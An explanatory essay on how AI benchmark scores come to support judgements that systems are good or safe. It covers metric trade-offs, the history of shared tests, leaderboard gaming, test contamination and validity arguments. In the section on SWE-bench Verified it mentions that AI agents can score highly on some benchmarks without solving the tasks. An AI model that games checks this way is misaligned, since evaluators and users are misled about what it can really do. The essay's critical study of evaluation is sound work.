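# The normative force of performance metrics in AI evaluation

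## How a score becomes a judgement that a system is good or safe

A performance metric is a rule that turns the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system into a number, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of test requests it declines to answer (its refusal rate). Developers publish these numbers when they launch a system, journalists repeat them, and buyers and officials consult them. People then use them to support judgements such as "this model is better than that one" or "this model is safe to release". The normative force of a metric is its power to support such judgements and so give someone a reason to prefer, approve, release or forbid a system.

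Most metrics belong to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides the typical benchmark in machine learning (AI in which programs learn from examples) into a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the metric is the share of images named correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as essentially solved. Almost everyone would agree that a program with that score reads these digits better than one that scores 88%. Most judgements about AI systems are harder to make, and a small invented example shows why.

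### Two detectors

Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants a detector to flag harmful prompts before the chatbot answers them. Its reviewers have labelled 1,000 test prompts, 100 as harmful and 900 as harmless. Detector A catches 60 of the harmful prompts and raises 9 false alarms. Detector B catches 95 and raises 90 false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | 60 | 95 |
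| Harmful prompts missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 900 harmless prompts) | 9 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| Precision | 87% | 51% |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a detector sorts correctly: A gets 60 harmful and 891 harmless prompts right, 951 out of 1,000. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful. A flags 69 prompts, 60 of them rightly, while nearly half of B's 185 flags are mistakes. Recall is the share of the harmful prompts that a detector flags. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

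F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A would top a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, precision or F1, and B would top one ranked by recall. A's lead on three of the four metrics doesn't show that it is the better detector, because the tally depends on which metrics someone chose to put in the table. Accuracy has no special standing either. Pavão explains in *How to judge a competition* that accuracy gives every item equal weight, so the larger class dominates the result when the classes differ in size. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on these prompts, half a point behind B, but would catch no harmful prompts. Pavão advises considering the real-world consequences of each kind of mistake. In medical diagnosis, where a missed disease may kill the patient, recall is a relevant metric; in finance, where a false alarm can trigger a losing trade, precision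 or F1 may serve better. Accuracy counts a missed harmful prompt and a false alarm as equally bad, which is a value judgement the company may not share.

The two detectors might be the same program. Many classifiers produce a probability, and an engineer picks the cut-off above which the program flags a prompt. With a lower cut-off, the program catches more harmful prompts but raises more false alarms. If A and B differ only in their cut-off, asking which is better is the same as asking where the company ought to set it.

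Organisations often answer such questions with a threshold, the score at which a decision should change. With the same numbers in the table, the company would pass only B if it demanded recall of at least 90%, and only A if it demanded precision of at least 80%.

### From outputs to a verdict

Take the verdict that the company should install B. Someone who starts from B's behaviour reaches it in four steps:

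1. Outputs: B flags 185 of the 1,000 prompts and lets the rest through.
2. Score: B's recall is 95%.
3. Claim about a property: B is good at recognising harmful prompts.
4. Judgement of what to do: the company should install B.

Once reviewers have decided which prompts count as harmful, the score can be calculated from the outputs. A claim that the system is skilled at recognising harmful prompts needs more evidence, because that skill is a construct, a property that a test aims to measure, and the 100 sample prompts may differ from the ones that real users type. Such claims are common at the frontier of the field. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which presents a benchmark of very hard academic questions, states that high accuracy on it would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes this statement with some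 scepticism. Even if the claim is true, it does not establish whether a hospital or a ministry should use the system.

Deciding what to do differs in kind from the earlier steps because it requires an evaluative premise, a claim about what matters or what is enough. Suppose the company has tested B on ten million real prompts and nobody doubts its recall of 95%. An employee may still object to installing B because it blocks one harmless prompt in ten, and she can do so without misreading any data. To answer her, the company has to add an evaluative premise, for example that catching 95% of harmful prompts is worth blocking a tenth of the harmless ones. More testing of B's recall cannot supply that premise, and she may accept or dispute it.

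David Hume noticed the general form of this gap in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (reprinted by Standard Ebooks). He observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how one could follow from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* sets out the dominant twentieth-century reading of this passage, which is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises.

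Scholars still disagree about whether Hume meant anything so sweeping. Some think he held only that people first discover virtue and vice through feeling, and that once they have the concepts they may infer moral conclusions from facts. The case of detector B doesn't depend on who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Francis Snare with a worry that does bear on metrics, which is that the dominant reading requires Hume to assume that factual statements are never evaluative. Somebody chose to report B's recall rather than its precision, and somebody decided what to label "harmful", even though "B's recall is 95%" looks like a plain fact. Evaluative premises can therefore enter well before the final judgement, through the labels and the choice of metric, where they are harder to spot.

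Stating the premise is sometimes unnecessary. Imagine a detector C that catches 95 harmful prompts with only 9 false alarms. It matches or beats A and B on every count, so preferring it requires only the premise that mistakes are bad. Comparisons on MNIST are mostly like this. The premise starts to matter when one system makes fewer errors of one kind but more of another, as with A and B, or when the question is whether a system is good enough rather than whether it is the best available. Detector C could lead every leaderboard and still miss five harmful prompts in a hundred, which might be tolerable for insults but not for requests about biological weapons. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the decision to act on a score as a separate inference, which requires, among other things, that the decision rule reflect utility, meaning how good or bad the results are.

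### How shared tests became the standard

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), benchmarks began as a tool for "computer selection" and were only later used to select algorithms. A buyer ran the same program on several machines to find the most suitable one. The buyer knew what the machine was for, and so supplied the premise about what made a machine good.

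AI research, by contrast, adopted shared tests out of distrust. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the practice to Bell Labs around 1960, where Highleyman and Kamentsky had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its own method of reading handwriting on its own samples. One method had a reported accuracy of 78.4%, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky reproduced it and tested it on their cards, its accuracy was 19.6%. Highleyman later mailed the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, though he warned that a proper standard should be more complete.

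The decisive change came from a funder. In the 1960s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, had given AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and the promised machines did not arrive. John Pierce of Bell Labs accused the field of living on deceit and glamour, and in the 1970s the money dried up. For a DARPA programme on speech recognition that began in 1986, the manager Charles Wayne proposed stricter evaluation as the way back. His scheme came to be known as the Common Task Framework. Everyone works on the same precisely defined task, with the same public training data and a measure of success that the organisers fix in advance, and each system then faces data that its builders have not seen. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, made the datasets and ran the evaluations. (*AI and the Everything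 in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM, who had promoted the idea since the middle of the decade.)

One of the first products was TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, released on CD-ROM in December 1988. Researchers disliked the testing at first, and some compared it to being back in first grade. But the chapter *Datasets*, from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, quotes the linguist Kenneth Church recalling that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Funders could now follow progress without taking the researchers' word for it. Orr and Kang describe this as a handover of funding decisions from people to numbers, which seems slightly too strong, because DARPA had already decided that it wanted machines to recognise speech. Given that aim, a falling error rate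 was a good reason to keep paying. The scores had normative force for DARPA because of this aim, and would not automatically have the same force for a later reader with a different one.

Public leaderboards then brought scores to many such readers. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept a list of results on his personal website; a snapshot from February 1999 in *Datasets* shows error rates from 12% for a simple linear method down to 0.7%. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. Contestants followed their standing on a live leaderboard, and in June 2009 a team passed the 10% threshold with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the winning system. Its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work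 of running such a complex system, and by then the company was moving to streaming, where it could observe what people watched and had less need to predict their ratings. The contest's rules made the 10% threshold decide who won the money, but not what Netflix should install.

### Who relies on scores, and why they might be entitled to

Researchers rely on benchmarks most openly. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the custom of justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the best previous score. The custom has spread to the natural sciences. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a 2024 Nobel Prize for models that predict protein structures, after those models had far outperformed all earlier methods in CASP, a long-running benchmark contest.

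For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy about how they use benchmarks. The interviewees valued benchmarks almost entirely as a signal that one model does better than another. Academics generally thought this signal was enough for tracking progress, but people in product and policy work often did not think it was enough for significant decisions, even when their own organisation had built the test. They have some reason for caution. The paper cites a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by its measured accuracy.

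According to the interviews, a low score can stop developers from deploying a model, but a high score does not guarantee deployment. This is sensible when a test covers only part of what matters, because one serious failure can be enough to reject a system, while a success provides no assurance about what was left untested. The sample is small, entirely based in the United States and mostly of one gender, so the interviews show how some practitioners reason but not how common that reasoning is.

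Regulators have begun to write performance measurement into law. Branford and Kraft read the European Union's AI Act as calling for benchmarking of the "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" of high-risk systems. Once those rules apply, benchmark scores, which researchers first used to compare methods, will help determine whether a system may enter the market.

People disagree about what makes a score a good reason to judge a system good or safe. Defenders of competitive testing say a metric has authority when rival teams compete on the same test under the same rules and the resulting ranking of systems holds up on other tests. Validity theorists, including Freiesleben and Zezulka, hold that a score supports a conclusion only if someone has stated the assumptions behind that conclusion and produced evidence for them. Others would rely on a metric only to the extent that it weights each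 kind of error by the harm it does to the people affected. Critics who deny that benchmarks are neutral, such as Branford and Kraft, argue that selecting the tasks, labels and metric involves ethical choices, which whoever made them should have to defend.

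## The case for competitive rankings on shared tests

Statisticians advise researchers to lock a test set away and use it once, because a team that keeps checking its work against the same answers may end up fitting only those answers. Machine learning researchers instead put test sets on the internet, where rival teams downloaded them and tried model after model on the same items. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on the institute's website. He accepts the standard complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and perpetuate social biases. But he argues, there and in a book of the same title (2026), that the field advanced so fast anyway because benchmarks rank models well even though they measure them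 badly. If he is right, readers have a reason to prefer the model that came first, even though they can learn little from its score of 90%.

### Why defenders trust an open contest

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits the field's speed to three habits that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing in challenges like those of DARPA's Common Task Framework. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers can download everything behind a new result and repeat the experiment within minutes, so they don't have to take a famous laboratory's word for it. In earlier decades, researchers published part of their code and described the rest in prose. Others who tried to repeat the work found that steps were missing, and experienced researchers learned to distrust results from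 other groups. Highleyman and Kamentsky had met a similar problem at Bell Labs.

Donoho also considers what a field lacks when it has only two of the habits. With data and code but no challenge, researchers ask different questions of the data and have no shared number to improve. If there is a challenge but the code isn't shared, as in the Netflix contest, everyone learns who won but cannot build on the winning method. Much clinical research lacks shared data, because patient records are private and only a few accredited researchers see them. Donoho admits that he accepted the need for challenges against his inclinations, but he now thinks they are essential because a single reproducible number gives a whole community something to argue about and try to beat.

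A program that predicts well on known examples may fail on new ones, and, as Hume argued, no formal proof can rule this out. In *Benchmarking Culture*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2026) says that machine learning researchers therefore persuade one another by demonstration. They may use any method, with or without a theory behind it, provided that it predicts well on data that others agree is hard. Recht points out that a claim of success is easier to defend under this system than a claim of impossibility, because a novice with a slightly different program may soon predict what a researcher said could not be predicted.

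A winner's score in an open contest has a kind of authority that a score on a developer's own test lacks. The makers of detectors A and B could each advertise a metric on which their own product came first, but in an open contest the metric is fixed before anyone knows who will do well on it. The losers also have a motive to look for mistakes in the winning entry, and they can check it themselves if the code is public. People who already accept the task and the metric therefore have a fair reason to prefer the winner, whatever they think of its developer, though this doesn't show that the metric is a good one.

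### Evidence that rankings survive a change of test

Even a fair contest produces a useless ranking if the order changes every time somebody collects new data. The best evidence that the order can stay the same comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs had to sort into a thousand categories. It was the central benchmark in computer vision in the 2010s, and a neural network's victory in its 2012 contest set off the boom in that technology.

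In 2019 a team that included Recht built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original collection procedure as closely as it could, and ran a broad range of existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. When the team did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and an improvement on the old test usually went with a larger improvement on the new one.

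That last finding helps identify the cause of the drop. If researchers had spent years fitting their models to the quirks of the old photographs, the most recent gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones, but they grew. The team concluded that the drop came from the new images being slightly harder, not from repeated use of the old test set.

In the same year, Simon Kornblith and two colleagues tested whether success on ImageNet carried over to other image datasets, using 16 models trained on ImageNet and 12 other datasets. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on the others. The correlation was 0.99 when the researchers trained only a final layer for each new task and 0.96 when they adjusted the whole network, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. However, prior training on ImageNet gave little benefit on two of the smaller datasets, which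 required fine distinctions between similar objects.

All 16 models had been trained on ImageNet, so the better ones may have been better learners or may only have learned more about that dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed this doubt by training six of the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on a new dataset. They built it from noisy web material, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in every other way. The six designs finished in the same order as they had on ImageNet. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 720. The match is less surprising because the designs came from different years and differed a good deal in accuracy, and large gaps are less likely to reverse than small ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the field made real progress over a decade than that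 one of two close rivals is better.

Scores can change a lot from one test to another while the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that accuracy on a new test equals 1.1 times accuracy on the old one, minus 20 points. A model with 70% on the old test gets 57% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets 68%. Both scores drop by at least 12 points, but the better model stays ahead, and its lead grows from 10 points to 11. The ranking stays the same whenever one formula relates old scores to new scores for all models and a higher old score always gives a higher new one.

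Mistakes in the answer key can have the same effect. On a test with yes-or-no answers, if a random tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that is truly right 90% of the time will score 82%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the ranking stays the same. Hardt's research group therefore concludes on its page *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, when annotators are unreliable, an organiser who wants to rank models does best to collect one label per item and spend the remaining money on more items.

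Small leads can be due to chance, which does not affect all models alike. On 1,000 random items, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will typically score about one percentage point above or below that, and a lead of a tenth of a point amounts to one answer. Hardt devotes a chapter of his book to the rule that the number of test items needed grows with the square of the precision wanted, so an organiser needs four times as many items to detect a difference half as large. Donoho concedes that some contests are so close that a set of random tweaks can win, and that competitions do not inevitably produce lasting knowledge. To separate the real advances from the lucky ones, he relies on the community's later review of the winning method, a review that requires the code.

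### Whether language models keep their order

The ImageNet evidence comes from programs that all learned from the same training data. Companies, by contrast, train large language models on huge collections of internet text, which differ from one company to the next and which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because its training data happened to contain more material like the test. Readers of a leaderboard cannot tell this advantage from ability, and unlike a harder set of photographs, it does not affect every contestant equally.

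Hardt's proposed remedy is to give each model the same additional training on material for the task before testing it. In 2025 he and two colleagues tried this with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. When they tested the models without this training, different benchmarks often produced conflicting rankings, even when they aimed at similar skills. After the training, the rankings agreed much better. This supports the theory, since it suggests that an underlying order exists and that unequal preparation was obscuring it.

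The procedure helps buyers less, because it ranks models by what they could become after extra training, whereas most customers use them as sold. It also requires retraining the models, which outsiders cannot do when a company offers its model only through its website, as many do. Recht (2025) warns in *Metascience of Pull Requests* that even when a company has published a model's parameters, researchers can learn only a limited amount by retraining it, because they do not know what text it was originally trained on.

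Language models also perform many tasks, and benchmarks often combine the results into one ranking. Hardt accepts that these combined rankings lack the stability of the ImageNet years, because adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. The case for rankings is therefore strongest for a single task with shared training data, and much weaker for the public leaderboards that now attract the most attention.

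### When the score becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to steer the economy. This idea is now called Goodhart's law and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Critics of benchmarks apply it to leaderboards. A score may be good evidence of ability when nobody is trying to raise it, but a company whose sales and share price depend on the score has reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest.

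As in the previous examples, a model's score can be treated as the sum of its ability and a bonus from preparing for the test. If every model gets the same bonus, every score overstates ability but the order is correct. The order is wrong when the weaker model's bonus exceeds the stronger model's by more than the difference in their abilities. Competition alone does not cause this, but unequal opportunities or unequal scruples among developers do, and recent cases include examples of both.

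LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to rate and rank the models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised second place on that leaderboard, but the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena later tested the version that people could download, and it came 32nd. Recht writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that Meta was caught cheating on its evaluations. That may be too harsh for this episode, since Meta's announcement did mention an experimental version, but anyone who chose the downloadable model because of the ranking would have been relying on a different version's result.

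*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a handful of large developers could test many variants privately on LMArena and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before the release of Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. Publishing only the best result can raise a score even if none of the variants is an improvement. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's rating by a typical 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. A competitor who can submit only one model doesn't get this bonus.

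Test items can also become less useful as models train on them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a model passes when its repair satisfies automatic checks. Developers widely quoted it as a measure of programming skill until February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit and declared the benchmark no longer useful for that purpose. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

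The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that models found hardest, not to the whole benchmark, but it still comes to about 82 problems, roughly a sixth of the total. The two defects also make each other worse. If a check accepts only the repair that the original programmers wrote, a model that remembers that repair will pass, while a model that devises a different, equally good one will fail. Near the top of the leaderboard, where the remaining problems are mostly the hard ones, further gains could reflect memory more than skill. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools, can also score highly on some benchmarks without solving the tasks at all.

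### Hidden tests, new tests and limited feedback

Defenders have a good reply to one version of the objection, which is that constant reuse must wear a test out. Suppose researchers settle on *k* models before they see any scores, and try all of them on *n* random test items. With a probability of at least 95%, every measured accuracy will lie within

√( ln(2*k* / 0.05) / (2*n*) )

of the model's true accuracy on items of that kind. With 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for a single model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. The number of contestants hardly matters.

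Feedback is the greater danger, because in a real contest a team looks at its last score, changes the model and tries again, and the model gradually comes to depend on the test items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how the public score then continues to rise while the true performance does not. In the worst case, the error after *k* rounds on *n* items can grow roughly with the square root of *k*/*n*. For a thousand rounds on 10,000 items, that is on the order of 30 points, which would make the scores worthless. To limit what contestants can learn, the Google researchers proposed giving them access to the test set only through a program that uses the test data sparingly and adds random noise to what it reveals.

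Reusing test sets has done far less harm in practice than in the worst case. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed no sign that reuse had misled anyone. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, shows contestants their scores on a public part of each test set during the contest and uses a private part to decide the winner. Researchers compared the two sets of results for more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of serious overfitting. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are stricter than Hardt about what a score can support, also accept that some dependence between models and test data need not invalidate the result, though it may call for a larger test.

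These findings concern people who learned about a test only through their scores, so they do not resolve the cases of LMArena and SWE-bench Verified. A larger test would not remove the advantage of a model that has trained on the test items or that differs from the product on sale.

To address those problems, defenders recommend keeping test data secret and replacing it. Kaggle staff argue in *Position* (2025) that evaluators of generative AI should consider test data leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or even sends it to a company's model. They would replace fixed public benchmarks with repeated contests that use new problems each time, in which independent teams all compete during the same limited period, so that nobody can train on the problems beforehand. Kaggle runs such contests, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the argument about leaks does not depend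 on where its proponents work.

The proposal explicitly puts protection from leaks above reproducibility when the two conflict. This gives up much of what Donoho valued, because outsiders cannot rerun a test on secret problems. They have to trust the organiser to write sensible items, keep them secret and treat the contestants equally. Neutral bodies can earn such trust, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology did with speech recognition. But the ranking's authority then depends partly on the organiser's reputation, so the claim that no authority needs to be trusted no longer holds.

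Replacing a test has limits too. Hardt's group studied "dynamic" benchmarks, in which people repeatedly collect new items that the current best model gets wrong, and proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds. A new test may also have faults, so somebody has to audit it as well, as OpenAI did in 2026 with SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark.

### Which research a leaderboard keeps alive

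Even a contest that nobody has gamed may do harm that its results don't show. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks determine which ideas are pursued long enough to show their worth. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one function and later became decisive for another, as jaw bones in early mammals became part of the ear. A research idea may also need time before its value becomes clear, and it will not get that time if reviewers and funders ask only whether it beats the current best score.

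In one of their historical cases, support vector machines did better than neural networks on benchmarks in the late 1990s, and researchers switched to them. Neural networks overtook them once larger datasets and faster chips were available. Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had tried neural methods by 1997, but statistical methods dominated for many years, partly because new systems had to compete with ones that others had spent years tuning.

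Two of the defenders add support. Lotfi and colleagues quote Recht's own description of machine learning as a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible and ignores those where it isn't". Donoho believes that other designs, easier to explain and much cheaper to run, could have matched the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Because that network won, it received the attention and investment, and its descendants had a decade of improvement that the alternatives never got.

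The objection is hard to weigh because every idea on the list survived, and nobody can count the ones that did not. Lotfi and colleagues also mention that the 2014 paper introducing generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that the paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it, so the rule about beating the best score was evidently not absolute. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that before shared benchmarks the field had plenty of variety but no means of settling disputes, which contributed to its cycles of hype and disappointment. They would keep benchmarks and add other ways for work to earn support, such as long-term funding and venues for research that doesn't lend itself to comparison.

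Their argument limits what a top ranking justifies. A company that needs a translation system this year has good reason to pick the one that translates best today, even if a neglected method would surpass it in ten years. A funder deciding which methods should exist in ten years has much less reason to follow the leaderboard.

### From first place to "better"

Ranking first on a shared test can support the claim that a model is better, provided that "better" means better at that sort of task, by that metric. The inference is strong when the lead is larger than chance would explain and the contestants had similar opportunities to prepare. Most ImageNet comparisons met these conditions. A buyer looking at a leaderboard for language models needs to know whether the tested model is the one on sale and what its makers knew about the test, but often can't find out. In that case, first place is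 a reason to shortlist the model and try it on the buyer's own work.

Even a perfect ranking cannot show whether a model is good enough for a particular use, as the defenders' own evidence illustrates. Suppose a museum wants to sort its photographs automatically and needs at least 75% accuracy. A model with 76% on the original ImageNet test meets that requirement, but after a drop of 11 to 14 points on newly collected photographs, it falls well short. It may still outperform all its rivals. The ranking stayed the same on the new test because it records only how the models compare with one another, not the absolute accuracy that the museum needs to know.

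A ranking is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. As with detector C, the model that ranks first on a safety test may still let through too many dangerous requests. Lotfi and colleagues add that a photograph has a correct label no matter who runs the test, whereas people have to work out together what should count as safe. They see no evidence yet that benchmark scores track real progress on safety the way they did on tasks like image recognition. Recht expects customers' spending to settle the value of generative AI and says that no leaderboard will help them decide. Spending may show whether a product is useful to its buyers, but it is a poor test of safety because the product can also harm people who never bought it.

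## The case that a score needs a validity argument

An arithmetic test that sorts eleven-year-olds sensibly into maths classes may be a poor way to choose accountants. People who study educational and psychological tests concluded from cases like this that only a particular reading or use of a test's scores can be valid, not the test itself. Likewise, the ImageNet ranking was a sound guide to which model was best, but not to whether that model met the museum's needs.

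This idea took decades to develop. Psychologists in the 1950s wanted to test traits, such as aspects of personality, that nobody can observe directly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed defining such a trait through a "nomological network", a set of stated laws connecting it to other traits and to behaviour. Samuel Messick later argued that validity also covers the values behind a test and the consequences of using it. In a 2013 article, Michael Kane described validation as writing out the whole argument from score to conclusion and then looking for its weakest step. Freiesleben and Zezulka build mainly on Kane when they apply this tradition to machine learning.

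Denny Borsboom and colleagues defend a rival view, that validity belongs to the test itself, for example because the trait being measured causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, since Borsboom's is about what validity is and Kane's is about how to establish it. There is not yet an agreed causal account of "reasoning" in a language model, so Kane's is the version that readers of benchmark scores can apply.

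### From a measurement to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measurement, meaning the scores of a set of models F. A stands for the assumptions, and I for the inference that somebody wants to draw. The formula reads "the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference". Someone who reports a score and announces a conclusion has relied on some A, even if they never wrote it down. Their procedure for bringing A into the open has four steps:

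1. State the intended inference exactly, including the property it concerns and how far it reaches.
2. List conditions under which the inference would follow.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Cut the inference back to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again.

A validity argument has the most effect when it leads developers to narrow their claims. A developer might start with "this model reasons like a physicist" and end with "this model answers multiple-choice physics questions as well as physics graduates do". A more ambitious conclusion needs more steps in the argument. Kane compares these steps to the spans of a bridge, where one broken span can stop the crossing even if the others are sound.

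Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of inference that people draw from benchmark scores, each with its own conditions.

| Inference | Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do about as well on new items from the same source | The model is independent of the test items; the items are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | The score or rank carries over to other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
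| Conceptualization | The score or rank reflects the task in general | The benchmark problem captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | The best score is about the best that any model could reach | The models are varied and the data plentiful; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score by a certain rule | The rule reflects utility; it is fair across subgroups; it has no harmful systemic effects |

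Generalization is the only one of the five with a settled mathematical treatment. A benchmark yields the empirical error, which is the average error over the *n* test items:

R̂(f) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for any difference between the model's answer and the label. Users care more about the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over everything the same source could produce. If the generalization conditions hold, then by the law of large numbers the empirical error is probably close to the expected error.

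The number of test items needed depends on the conclusion. Detector B caught 95 of 100 harmful prompts, which is compatible with a true recall from about 89% to 98%. That is plenty to show that B has better recall than A, which caught 60, but not quite enough to show that B meets a 90% threshold.

Extrapolation and conceptualization are similar, but they need different evidence. Researchers can support an extrapolation by running the models on other benchmarks, but to support a conceptualization they have to think about what the task is. The ImageNet contest gave a program five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any matched the label. For a photograph labeled "miniature schnauzer", a program that guessed miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan would pass. One that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would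 fail, although all five guesses are plausible for a dog on a street. Adding more photographs would not expose this fault, because it lies in the scoring rule.

All these conditions are sufficient for their inferences, but a weaker set is sometimes enough, particularly when the conclusion is modest.

### When the conclusion is an action

Unlike the other conditions, the conditions on a decision are normative. The utility condition is the evaluative premise the company needed before installing detector B, namely that the extra catches are worth the false alarms.

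The company also has to show that its rule is fair. If 100 of the 900 harmless prompts came from people writing in a second language, and B flagged 30 of these and 60 of the other 800, the false-alarm rate would be 30% for the second-language writers and 7.5% for everyone else. B's accuracy, precision and recall would not change. The company therefore needs a further evaluative premise about how large a gap it may accept.

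Systemic effects are the hardest to foresee. In the standard example from education, schools start teaching to a test once it matters, which changes what pupils learn. Users whom B keeps blocking might move to a chatbot with no detector. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, would have the company compare such effects with those of the alternative rules, since doing nothing also has effects.

Because interpreting a score is separate from using it, showing that installing B would be unfair does not show that the recall figure is mistaken.

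### The Fragile Families Challenge

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the whole scheme to the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 sociology contest. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 families with children born in large US cities, mostly to unmarried parents, six times over 15 years. The organisers invited contestants to predict six outcomes for the children and their households when the children were 15, including school grades, a measure of perseverance called "grit", and whether the household had recently suffered material hardship. Contestants submitted 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning.

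The metric was a version of R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for every child. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on that guess. The best models scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. At 0.19, the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was only 10% smaller than it would be from guessing the average.

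A minister might read these results and conclude that governments should stop using predictions about individuals to decide who gets help. To reach that conclusion from the scores, the minister would have to make all five inferences.

The generalization is solid because the organisers scored the models on a survey wave that was not yet public, so nobody could have fitted a model to the answers. The ranking was less reliable. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner changed more than half the time for grades and nearly a quarter of the time for grit. On ImageNet, by contrast, only the ranking was reliable. The unstable ranking does not weaken the minister's argument, which depends only on how badly every model did.

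Extrapolation works for some outcomes, since other researchers have also found it hard to predict reoffending, individual deaths and long-term unemployment. But one study of people in their forties reached 0.53 on the same metric when predicting hourly wages, and another reported high accuracy in predicting which students would drop out.

The conceptualization is weaker still, because "life outcomes" covers very different things. The families in the survey were poorer and led less settled lives than most Americans, and fifteen is a volatile age. The squared-error metric also penalises large misses heavily, which suited organisers who wanted to find families with surprising outcomes but may not suit a minister.

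The claim about predictability is the weakest part of the argument. The survey recorded 12,942 features, about three times the number of families, so the models may have had too few examples to learn from. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some errors came from coarse or wrongly recorded answers, some from facts the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family, and some from events after the survey. Better questionnaires could fix some of the recording errors and missing facts, and only the later events were impossible for any survey to record at the time.

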